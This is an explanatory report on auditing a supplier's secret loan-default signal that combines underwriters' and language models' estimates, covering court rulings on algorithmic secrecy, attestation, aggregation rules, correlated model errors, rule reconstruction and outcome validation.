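In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a school district that knew little more about its teachers' scores than the teachers did. The software company SAS produced the scores by comparing the growth in students' test results with the state average, and the district could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores. SAS kept its algorithms secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district admitted that it did not check the scores or hire anyone to do so.

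The district gave teachers a general description of the method, which wasn't enough to verify a score. Their expert had far more access to the code than a teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores. To correct an error in one teacher's information, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's scores. Buyers of a signal whose scores must be recalculated together should settle in advance who pays for corrections.

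The court let the teachers proceed with their claim that they had been denied a fair procedure, but it didn't order SAS to reveal anything. It reasoned that when a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The teachers lost their other claims, including one that using the scores was irrational, because the constitution permits governments to use imprecise tools. AFT, the national teachers' union, reported that the district later agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses. A private lender doesn't have the same constitutional duty, but it can also end up defending decisions it can't check.

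In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey went further and ordered access. Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had published its methods but treated the source code as a trade secret. The company offered to let a defence expert view the code under supervision, with notes taken only by hand and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach.

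The company's founder had estimated that reading all 170,000 lines of code, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. The court found that this estimate undermined the claim that a visual inspection would be adequate. The defence expert had said he needed to run and test the code. The court held that a defendant who shows a particular need can have the code, along with testing records, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. Such an order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it, and a judge can punish violations. When deciding whether to grant access, judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant facts.

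Cybergenetics had offered its validation studies as a substitute for the code. The court counted 36 studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the company's founder was an author of six of them. None had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a group that submitted arguments to the court, added that the version used in the case was newer than every study the company and prosecutors cited. A buyer who isn't told of changes could likewise rely on a validation of software it no longer uses.

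Code reviews of other forensic programs also influenced the judges. One review had found that a program used in thousands of New York prosecutions didn't work as intended. The judges also cited coding errors in a second program, STRmix. STRmix (2021) replied that some statements in the briefs about its software were incorrect.

Other courts may not follow the New Jersey ruling. Eighteen courts had already refused requests for independent review of TrueAllele's code, and the ruling rests partly on the rights of criminal defendants. But the judges also noted that US courts often order the disclosure of source code in civil lawsuits, under similar protection. A supplier that refuses to show an auditor its rule might therefore have to disclose it later to an opponent's expert in a lawsuit.

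### Independent reviewers and attestation

The supplier and the lender can agree on a similar arrangement without going to court. A reviewer they both trust signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the rule and reports the findings to the lender, which never sees the rule. The EU's highest court took a related approach to credit scoring in 2025, when it had regulators and courts weigh disputed trade secrets. The reviewer may have its own interests, and Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to who funds the work. The lender should also insist that the report state what the reviewer was not allowed to see.

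Such a review can't show that the supplier keeps using the rule the reviewer approved. Remote attestation addresses this with hardware. In Bicakci's proposed design for grant agencies, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software, model, scoring criteria and instructions when the system starts. Changing any of them changes the fingerprint. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and an outside verifier compares it with a published list of approved fingerprints. The model then scores the file in a sealed-off part of the machine that even the machine's operator can't read. The system signs a timestamped record that links the fingerprints of the file and the result.

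If every check succeeds, an auditor has evidence that the declared model ran with the declared instructions and criteria, that it processed the submitted file, and that nobody altered the result afterwards. If software removed hidden text from the file first, the record includes fingerprints of the file from before and after the removal. The checks don't show that the model is accurate or fair, or that the scoring criteria make sense, so a bad model that the agency applies consistently would still pass.

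The evidence also depends on the chip maker's keys, on the hardware having no undiscovered flaws, and on whoever maintains the approved list. Bicakci recommends an independent custodian because an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper describes a design but gives no measurements from a working system, so the resources it would need in practice are uncertain.

The loan signal would be harder to attest than a single model. The supplier would have to run all six language models this way, or persuade the companies that host them to do so. Bicakci also lists linking evidence across several stages as an open problem. For the four underwriters, attestation could show that the figure 0.05 entered the calculation, but not that anyone had read the file.

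Alternatively, a zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret parts, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. Bicakci considers these proofs too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters, but a combining rule is a much smaller calculation. The supplier could publish a cryptographic commitment to its ten weights in January, which would fix them without revealing them. In June it could prove that the same weights had produced 0.20 from the ten estimates. The lender would then know that the rule hadn't changed, but not whether it was a good rule.

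### When the supplier refuses

If the supplier refuses most of this access, the lender can limit what depends on the signal, as a bank would with a model it hasn't finished validating. It could let a low signal speed up an approval and have a loan officer decide every other application from the file. A mistaken high signal would then delay an applicant's decision but wouldn't lead to an automatic decline. Mistaken low signals would still produce bad loans, but the lender already has a reason to look for those errors.

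Tests can make up for some of the missing access. Before buying, the lender could send the supplier 5,000 old applications while withholding their known outcomes. It could submit 200 of them twice to see whether the signals match, and check whether the signals predict default better than a simple model of its own. If they don't, the lender has no reason to accept the secrecy. If they do much better, it has a reason to continue negotiating, but it still doesn't know why the signals work or when they might stop working.

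The lender shouldn't buy the signal for automatic declines if the supplier refuses test cases, judge-level logs and notice of changes. The lender would have only past results to rely on, and couldn't tell whether they came from the current version. A plain average of a few models that the lender runs itself might be less accurate, but the lender could test the rule and record every judge's estimate.

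## Examining how the judgments are combined

An auditor who can see each judge's estimate beside the final signal can begin the first part of the validation, conceptual soundness. This means identifying the combining rule's assumptions about the judges and checking whether those assumptions hold for the judges the supplier uses.

The table applies five common rules to the loan applicant, for whom four underwriters each estimated 0.05 and six language models each estimated 0.30. In the formulas, p₁ to pₙ are the n judges' probabilities, and L₁ to Lₙ are the same probabilities as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The lender declines the application if the combined probability is 0.18 or above.

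| Rule | Formula | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 0.20 | Decline |
| Median | Middle value, or the mean of the middle two if n is even | 0.30 | Decline |
| Weighted average | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 (here, half for each group) | 0.175 | Approve |
| Average of log-odds | L = (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n, then 1/(1 + e^(−L)) | 0.16 | Approve |
| Extremized average of log-odds | 1/(1 + e^(−aL)), with a above 1 (here, 1.5) | 0.07 | Approve |

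A probability of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94, and 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. With four underwriters at 0.05 and six models at 0.30, the average log-odds is −1.69, or a probability of 0.16. Extremizing pushes a combined probability towards 0 or 1, here by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 1.5 changes −1.69 to −2.53, or a probability of 0.07. The ten estimates are the same in every row, but the lender declines the applicant under two of the rules and approves the loan under the other three.

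### What each rule assumes

The plain average makes sense if all the judges are estimating the same true probability and their errors are random, so that the errors partly cancel. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call this the measurement-error framework. They find it implausible for forecasters because it assumes that they all apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. Judges also differ because they know or notice different things. Averaging still removes noise well, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that noise reduction accounted for almost all of its benefit in geopolitical forecasting.

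A weighted average adds the assumption that some judges are better than others and that the supplier knows which. If the models together get a weight of w, the loan signal is 0.05 + 0.25w, which reaches 0.18 when w is 52%. The supplier therefore needs a reason for giving the models 60% of the weight rather than 50%. The usual reason is past accuracy, but measuring it requires questions with known answers. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that judges who estimate probabilities need many more of these questions than judges who estimate quantities. When no such questions are available, Hanea and colleagues propose stand-ins for accuracy, such as the quality of a judge's reasoning or openness to changing their mind. An auditor should ask which kind of evidence the supplier used to set the weights.

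The median suits a group in which most judges are roughly right and a few may be badly wrong. It is unaffected by how far the extreme estimates lie from the rest, which protects the signal from a typing error but is a problem when the judges form two camps. In the loan example, the larger camp determines the whole result. If one of the six models had agreed with the underwriters, the median would have dropped from 0.30 to 0.175 and the lender would have approved the loan.

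Averaging log-odds assumes that judges' errors are about the same size on that scale, where differences near 0 or 1 count for more. The gap between 0.01 and 0.05 is about nine times as large in log-odds as the gap between 0.30 and 0.34, which is why the underwriters' low estimates pull the signal down to 0.16. A single judge who is nearly certain can also move the average a lot. If one underwriter had answered 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the log-odds average would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.09, while the plain average would have fallen only from 0.20 to 0.195. An estimate of exactly zero has infinite log-odds, so the supplier must replace it with another value, such as the 0.001 that Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used. The auditor should ask what limit the supplier uses, because the choice can change a decision.

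### How much to extremize

Even when each judge is well calibrated, an average of their probabilities tends to be too close to 0.5. Satopää and colleagues explain why with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip come up heads and correctly answers 2/3. The best combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 4/5 if they saw separate flips of the same coin, because they then have two pieces of evidence. In log-odds, 4/5 is twice as far from even odds as 2/3, so the right extremizing factor, which multiplies the average log-odds, is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Nobody can tell which case applies from the two forecasts alone.

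Real judges usually share some of their information. The paper derives a factor for judges who each use the same share of the relevant information, δ, and who each have a proportion λ of it in common with any other judge. The factor is γ√(1−δ)/√(1−δγ), where γ = n/(1 + (n−1)λ). It applies on the probit scale, which behaves much like log-odds. If ten judges each use a tenth of the relevant information, the formula gives these factors:

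| Information that any two judges share | Extremizing factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 4.2 |

On these assumptions, a supplier that extremizes by 1.5 is in effect claiming that its judges share about two thirds of their information. All ten judges in the loan example read the same file, so their overlap may be much higher and the right factor closer to 1. But overlap depends on the information each judge uses, so it could also be lower if the underwriters notice things that the models miss. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, extremizing generally improved the averaged forecasts, but teams of the best forecasters needed little or none. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to the team members being well informed and working together, which left little evidence that only one of them had used.

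The starting point matters as much as the factor. For simplicity, the paper's model gives the event a 50% chance before anyone has seen any evidence, so extremizing pushes every probability below 0.5 down towards 0. But loan defaults are much rarer. Suppose 10% of the lender's borrowers default. An estimate of 0.16 is then evidence that this applicant is riskier than usual, and combining separate pieces of such evidence should raise the estimate. Multiplying the distance from 10% by 1.5, again in log-odds, gives 0.19, and the lender declines the applicant, whereas multiplying the distance from 50% gave 0.07. An auditor who learns that a supplier extremizes should therefore ask what starting point it uses.

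Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, in *Partial Information Framework*, cite a mathematical result showing that no weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is the best possible rule by expected squared error. But the better rule depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the supplier has to estimate. In the preprint of the 2016 paper, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) tested such a rule on 123 geopolitical questions, and the Brier score improved from 0.132 for the plain average to 0.123. A supplier without a good estimate of the overlap can reasonably use the plain average, provided it knows that the result will probably be too cautious.

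### When judges make the same mistakes

Ten judges are worth less than ten if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance v, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error of their average then has a variance of v(1 + (n−1)r)/n. With m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

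m = n/(1 + (n−1)r)

Six language models whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, since even a hundred would count as 1.66 and the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

An auditor can use this number to weigh the two groups in the loan example. Suppose the underwriters' errors correlate at only 0.2, so the four count as 2.5 judges. If the two groups' errors are unrelated and all ten judges are equally accurate, the models should get 1.5/4 of the weight, or 37.5%. The signal is then 0.14 and the lender approves the loan. If the models are individually more accurate, they should get more weight. The decline would stand only if a typical model's error variance were no more than about 55% of a typical underwriter's. The supplier may be able to show this, but its plain average gives the models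 60% of the weight even if it can't.

### How often language models err together

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

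In the same study, 20 models also rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to reading a loan file. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may reflect the human raters' own quirks, since fit for a job is partly a matter of opinion.

Models from the same company shared more errors on the leaderboards. More accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even if they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A list of suppliers' names is therefore weak evidence that judges are independent.

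Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two AI-written answers. They compared several panels on the same 400 pairs, all of which already had a trusted verdict.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five small open models | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
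| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90% |
| The six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The panel with the lowest effective number was also the most accurate. Its three members were each right about 92% of the time, so they had few errors to share. The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel adds, not how accurate its judges are, and a supplier could raise it by recruiting poor judges who make unusual mistakes. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, so an auditor should also ask for each judge's accuracy.

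Unanimous agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so agreement among models may be more reliable on clearer questions.

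Across three sets of questions, the best single model did about as well as the nine-judge panel on one and better on the other two. More sophisticated combining rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. A panel can still be a sensible precaution, because a supplier would need questions with known answers to find out which model is best. But the supplier can't justify a high price just because the panel has nine judges.

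Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors correlate at r, that frequency is e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂)). Across 15 open models, pairing different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading the models' answers. For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, this would reduce shared mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3% under the formula. Halving both error rates while leaving r at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0%. In the paper's data, pairing across families cut shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. A supplier choosing between a more accurate judge and a more different one should not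 assume that the more different one is better.

None of these experiments used loan files, so the auditor needs to measure r among the supplier's own judges. Comparing the judges' estimates with actual defaults would exaggerate r, because when a borrower with an excellent file unexpectedly loses a job and defaults, all ten judges are wrong at once, however independently they read the file. The auditor could instead ask experienced loan officers to agree on careful estimates for a few hundred files, then measure how the judges' estimates differ from theirs, much as Kim and colleagues did with résumés. The result would depend on how well the officers estimate.

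Shared errors also affect people who apply to more than one firm. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen interviewees at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, but a good applicant whom one model misjudges is more likely to be misjudged by the next.

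### Testing the rule with invented estimates

If the supplier lets the auditor enter made-up estimates directly into the combining rule, the auditor can learn a lot about the rule from four quick tests. Each checks for a property that most people would expect a fair rule to have, though some sound rules lack it, as the last column shows.

| Test | What the auditor does | Sound rules that fail |
|---|---|---|
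| Unanimity | Sets all ten judges to 0.10 and checks whether the signal is 0.10 | Extremizing; correcting for judges who usually guess too high |
| Rising estimate | Raises one judge's probability and checks whether the signal rises | The median; a weighted average that gives this judge no weight; a rule that drops outliers |
| Order | Swaps two judges' estimates and checks whether the signal stays the same | Any rule that gives better judges more weight |
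| Duplication | Adds an exact copy of one judge and checks whether the signal stays the same | The plain average; the average of log-odds |

If all ten judges give 0.10, extremizing by multiplying the log odds by 1.5 gives 0.04. That is defensible if the judges reached 0.10 from separate evidence, but not if they all relied on the same line of the file.

A reasonable precaution against outliers can make a signal fall when a judge's probability rises, which an auditor could mistake for a fault. Suppose the supplier removes any estimates that are far from the rest and averages the remainder. If one model's estimate goes from 0.30 to 0.95, the rule removes it and the signal drops from 0.20 to 0.19. The auditor should ask where the cut-off lies and how often it removes the estimate of a judge who turns out to be right.

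The order test checks whether it matters which judge gave which estimate. A supplier that claims to weigh judges by accuracy should fail it, because swapping estimates between judges should change the signal. The auditor can also keep each estimate with its own judge and change only the order in which the judges are listed. A change in the signal would then be much harder to defend, and might mean that the supplier uses a language model to combine the estimates.

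Copying one of the models raises the plain average from 0.200 to 0.209. Suppliers can add near-copies by accident, for example by counting two versions of the same model as separate judges. A plain average is acceptable if the supplier controls which judges join the panel. Otherwise the supplier needs a rule that accounts for shared errors.

No rule can pass the last three tests together. If neither adding copies of a judge nor swapping judges changes the signal, it can depend only on which different values appear, here 0.05 and 0.30, and not on how many judges gave each one. If one underwriter then moves from 0.05 to 0.30, both values still appear, so the signal can't rise. Every supplier's rule will therefore fail at least one test, and the auditor's job is to find out whether the supplier had a good reason. The most worrying failures are those that contradict what the supplier has said.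 If it claims to take a plain average but ten estimates of 0.10 produce 0.13, it is making an undisclosed adjustment.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a further check on the language models themselves, which doesn't require the auditor to know the correct answers. They give a model two claims in separate requests, where exactly one of the claims must be true. If the model accepts both, it has made a mistake. For the loan signal, the auditor could ask each model for the probability that the applicant will default, and separately for the probability that the applicant won't. If a model answers 0.30 and 0.85, at least one answer is wrong because the two should add up to 1. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a model is accurate, since its answers can be consistent and still wrong.

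### Estimating the hidden weights

If the supplier won't accept invented estimates, the auditor can try to work out the rule from past signals. One applicant is never enough to identify the rule, because different rules can produce the same signal. In the loan example, a plain average gives 0.20, and so does an average of log-odds that puts 74% of the weight on the models. A second applicant can separate these two rules. If the underwriters estimate 0.02 and the models 0.50, the plain average gives 0.31 and the weighted log-odds rule gives 0.27. Other rules would still fit both applicants, so the auditor needs many cases in which the judges disagree in different ways.

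Regression is the standard method for estimating how the judgments are combined. With 1,000 past applications, the auditor could use 800 to find the constant b₀ and the weights b₁ to b₁₀ that bring b₀ + b₁p₁ + … + b₁₀p₁₀ as close as possible to the supplier's signals, where p₁ to p₁₀ are the judges' probabilities. The auditor would then repeat the fit with log-odds in place of probabilities, for both the judges and the signal. Whichever version better predicts the signals for the remaining 200 applications is the better description of the rule.

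If the rule is a fixed weighted average and the supplier rounds its signals to two decimal places, a good reconstruction should rarely miss by much more than 0.005. Larger misses suggest that the supplier changed the rule partway through, uses an input that the auditor hasn't seen, or combines the estimates in some other way. In the log-odds version, ten weights of 0.15 add up to 1.5, which suggests that the supplier extremizes the average by that factor.

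Individual weights are hard to determine when judges are similar. If two models nearly always give the same estimate, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the predicted signal, so the auditor can estimate their combined weight but not how it is split between them. The auditor should report a total weight for the six models, with a margin of error. This total also matters most for the loan applicant, since a weighted average leads to a decline only if the models' total weight is at least 52%.

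### A reconstruction of company ratings

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) used regression to reconstruct six suppliers' ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. The ratings often disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs of suppliers, compared with 0.99 between credit ratings from different agencies.

The researchers obtained the 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety. For each of 924 companies, they averaged each supplier's indicators within each category. They regressed each supplier's overall ratings on its category scores, allowing no negative weights. The table gives R², the share of the variation in a supplier's ratings that this reconstruction explains.

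| Supplier | R² |
|---|---|
| KLD | 0.99 |
| S&P Global | 0.98 |
| Moody's ESG | 0.96 |
| Refinitiv | 0.92 |
| Sustainalytics | 0.90 |
| MSCI | 0.79 |

Neural networks and other flexible methods did no better than these simple weighted sums. The figure for KLD is less impressive than it looks because KLD supplied only lists of strengths and weaknesses, and the researchers created its overall rating themselves by subtracting one total from the other (Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon, 2020, an earlier version of the study). MSCI's lower figure is unsurprising, since MSCI adjusts its ratings by industry and the researchers fitted a single set of weights to all industries.

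After reconstructing the six rules, Berg and colleagues could work out why the ratings disagreed. Differences in measurement, where suppliers assess the same category in different ways, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, where one supplier covers a category that another leaves out, accounted for 38%. Differences in weights accounted for only 6%. Suppliers disagreed even on simple facts, such as whether a company had separate people as chair and chief executive, where their scores correlated at just 0.59.

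Recovering all six sets of weights exactly would therefore explain very little of the disagreement. An auditor has reason not to spend the whole budget on the combining rule, since how the judges read the file and what the file leaves out may matter more. However, the 6% is an average for one industry, and weights matter most when judges are far apart, as in the loan example, where the weights decide the result.

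The study also found that when a supplier gave a company a high score in one category, it tended to give that company high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that suppliers often assign an analyst to a whole company, not to one category across many companies. A supplier of loan signals could create the same problem by asking one language model to rate an applicant's income, debts and written statement in a single request. The model's three ratings might look like separate evidence when they largely reflect one overall impression.

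### Good imitations can explain a signal differently

A reconstruction that predicts the signal well may still work differently from the real rule. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu et al., 2026) showed this by repeating an audit of how Amazon ranks products. The Markup, a news organisation, had no access to Amazon's system, so it trained a model on public listings to imitate the rankings. Rawal and colleagues built several such imitations, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72, and used a standard method to measure how much each input mattered. In The Markup's imitation, the most important inputs were the product's status as an Amazon brand and its reviews. Another imitation with the same accuracy gave a different order of importance. A company that dislikes an audit's findings could therefore train an equally accurate imitation that gives a more convenient explanation.

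Rawal and colleagues propose a method that measures how well each recorded input predicts the system's decisions, without building an imitation of the system. The method also ranked being an Amazon brand as the strongest predictor, and it showed that products sold by Amazon itself had an advantage that the imitations had not shown. But an input can predict a decision without causing it. If self-employed applicants tend to have irregular income, self-employment will help to predict a high loan signal even if every judge looks only at income.

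The Amazon imitations were wrong about three times in ten, so many different explanations could fit the results. A reconstruction of the loan signal that is accurate to the second decimal place allows fewer explanations, but weight can still shift between similar judges with little effect on accuracy. The auditor can fit several versions and report only the findings that hold in all of them. If a finding holds in only some versions, the auditor has reason to ask the supplier for a direct test that changes one judge's estimate and keeps the other nine the same.

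## Checking the signal against what happened

Outcomes analysis, the second part of the validation, tests whether the signal predicts what happens, which an auditor can't learn just from knowing how a supplier combines its judges. For the loan signal, the auditor checks whether about 10% of borrowers with signals near 0.10 defaulted, and whether a simpler method would have predicted defaults just as well. These checks should be defined before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen the results can pick the definition, period or comparison that makes the signal look best.

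### Fixing the outcome and the period

"Default" can mean that a borrower fell 90 days behind or that the lender wrote the loan off. A borrower who loses a job, misses three payments and then catches up has defaulted only in the first sense. The loan signal is an estimate for 12 months, so an auditor who counts defaults after eight months will find too few and may wrongly conclude that the signal is too high. Before looking at any results, the auditor should write down the definition of default, the period, the measure of accuracy and how to count borrowers who repay early.

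A hospital study shows how much the definition can matter. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the second version of this score with three standard definitions of sepsis across 198,494 hospital visits. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The other measure, the AUPRC, is higher when more of the patients the score flags have sepsis.

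| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The scores were the same in every row. A supplier could truthfully report 0.94 and a critic 0.85. The best row also depends on the measure, since the score did best on SEP-1 by AUROC and on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC.

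Auditors also need to decide in advance what counts as one case. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same version at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.82 when they counted each hospital stay once, and 0.75 when they checked every 15-minute score against what happened in the following four hours. A lender has a similar choice when one person applies three times in a month.

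### Using cases the supplier has not seen

A supplier that fits its weights to past loans will also fit some chance patterns in those loans, so the signal will look better on those loans than on new ones. SR 26-2 mentions two kinds of test that avoid this. An out-of-sample test uses cases the supplier held back, and an out-of-time test uses cases from a later period. If the supplier fitted its weights to loans from 2022 to 2024, testing the signal on loans from 2025 would also show whether the weights still work after interest rates or the economy have changed.

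A language model asked to predict a company's bankruptcy may have been trained on reports of it. When outcomes are public, the auditor should test the signal on events that happened after the newest model's training data ends. This is less of a problem for personal loans, whose outcomes are rarely public.

The cases should also come from the place where the user will rely on the signal. Epic released its first sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the score on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *A Systematic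 Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, and so learns little from a score that rises afterwards.

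These results describe the first version of Epic's product. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different statistical method and can be tuned by each hospital system to its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

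The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the right thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

A signal can also influence the outcome that the auditor uses to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts doctors to order them, the alert will appear to have been right. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by recording the scores without showing them to clinicians. Similarly, if a lender charges higher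 interest to people with higher signals, the extra interest may cause some of the defaults that the signal seems to predict. The lender could avoid this by collecting the signal for a year while deciding loans as before.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

The lender's results cover only applicants with signals below 0.18, because nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the signal is far too high for self-employed people, the lender will refuse most of them and its results will never show the mistake.

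The most reliable remedy is to approve some applicants above the threshold at random. Suppose the lender approves 400 randomly chosen applicants with signals near 0.20. If the signal is right, about 80 will default, with a standard deviation of 8. If only 50 do, the signal is much too high in this range. The experiment may cost fairly little, because a lender with a sensible threshold should roughly break even at 0.18 and lose only a little at 0.20. Applicants at 0.40 would cost more, so the lender could approve fewer of them or offer smaller loans. The choice must be random because if loan officers picked the most promising applicants, the default rate would be low even if the signal were accurate for the whole group.

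Without such an experiment, the auditor has to rely on weaker evidence. The lender may have old loans that it approved under a looser policy and would now refuse. Credit bureau records may show how refused applicants fared with other lenders, although those who found a loan elsewhere were probably better risks than those who didn't. Statistical methods known as reject inference use the records of accepted applicants to estimate how refused ones would have behaved. They typically assume that two people with the same recorded details are equally likely to default, whether or not the lender accepted them. But if the lender refuses everyone at 0.18 or above, it has no accepted applicants in that range, and the method has to extrapolate from applicants below that level.

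The auditor can at least report how much depends on such assumptions. If the lender refused 4,000 people last year and 10% to 25% of them would have defaulted, then 3,000 to 3,600 would have repaid.

Refusals also distort comparisons between signals. The lender has already removed the applicants with the highest signals, so the signal varies less among approved loans and is less able to separate good loans from bad. A signal that the lender has never used keeps more of its range, so it may look better on approved loans alone than it would on all applicants.

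### Testing calibration

To test calibration, the auditor groups loans with similar signals and compares the expected number of defaults with the actual number. For 400 loans with signals near 0.10, the expected number is 400 × 0.10 = 40. If the loans default independently of each other, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 6. Suppose 58 borrowers default. That is 18 more than expected, or three standard deviations. If the signal were well calibrated, 58 or more defaults would occur only about three times in a thousand, so the auditor has strong evidence that the signal is too low.

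That conclusion depends heavily on the loans defaulting independently. A recession or a factory closure can push many borrowers into default together. If the defaults of any two loans have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 6 to about 13, and 58 is only 1.3 standard deviations above 40. The signal was still too low for that year's loans, but the auditor can't tell from one year whether it will be too low for the next. Loans from several periods would help. So would the other groups of signals, because a recession should raise defaults in all of them, whereas a fault in the signal may affect only one.

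An auditor who checks many groups will also find some false alarms. If the signal is perfectly calibrated and the auditor checks ten independent groups, there is a 37% chance that at least one group will be more than two standard deviations from its expected number. A single deviation of that size is a reason to collect more data but is not enough to reject the signal.

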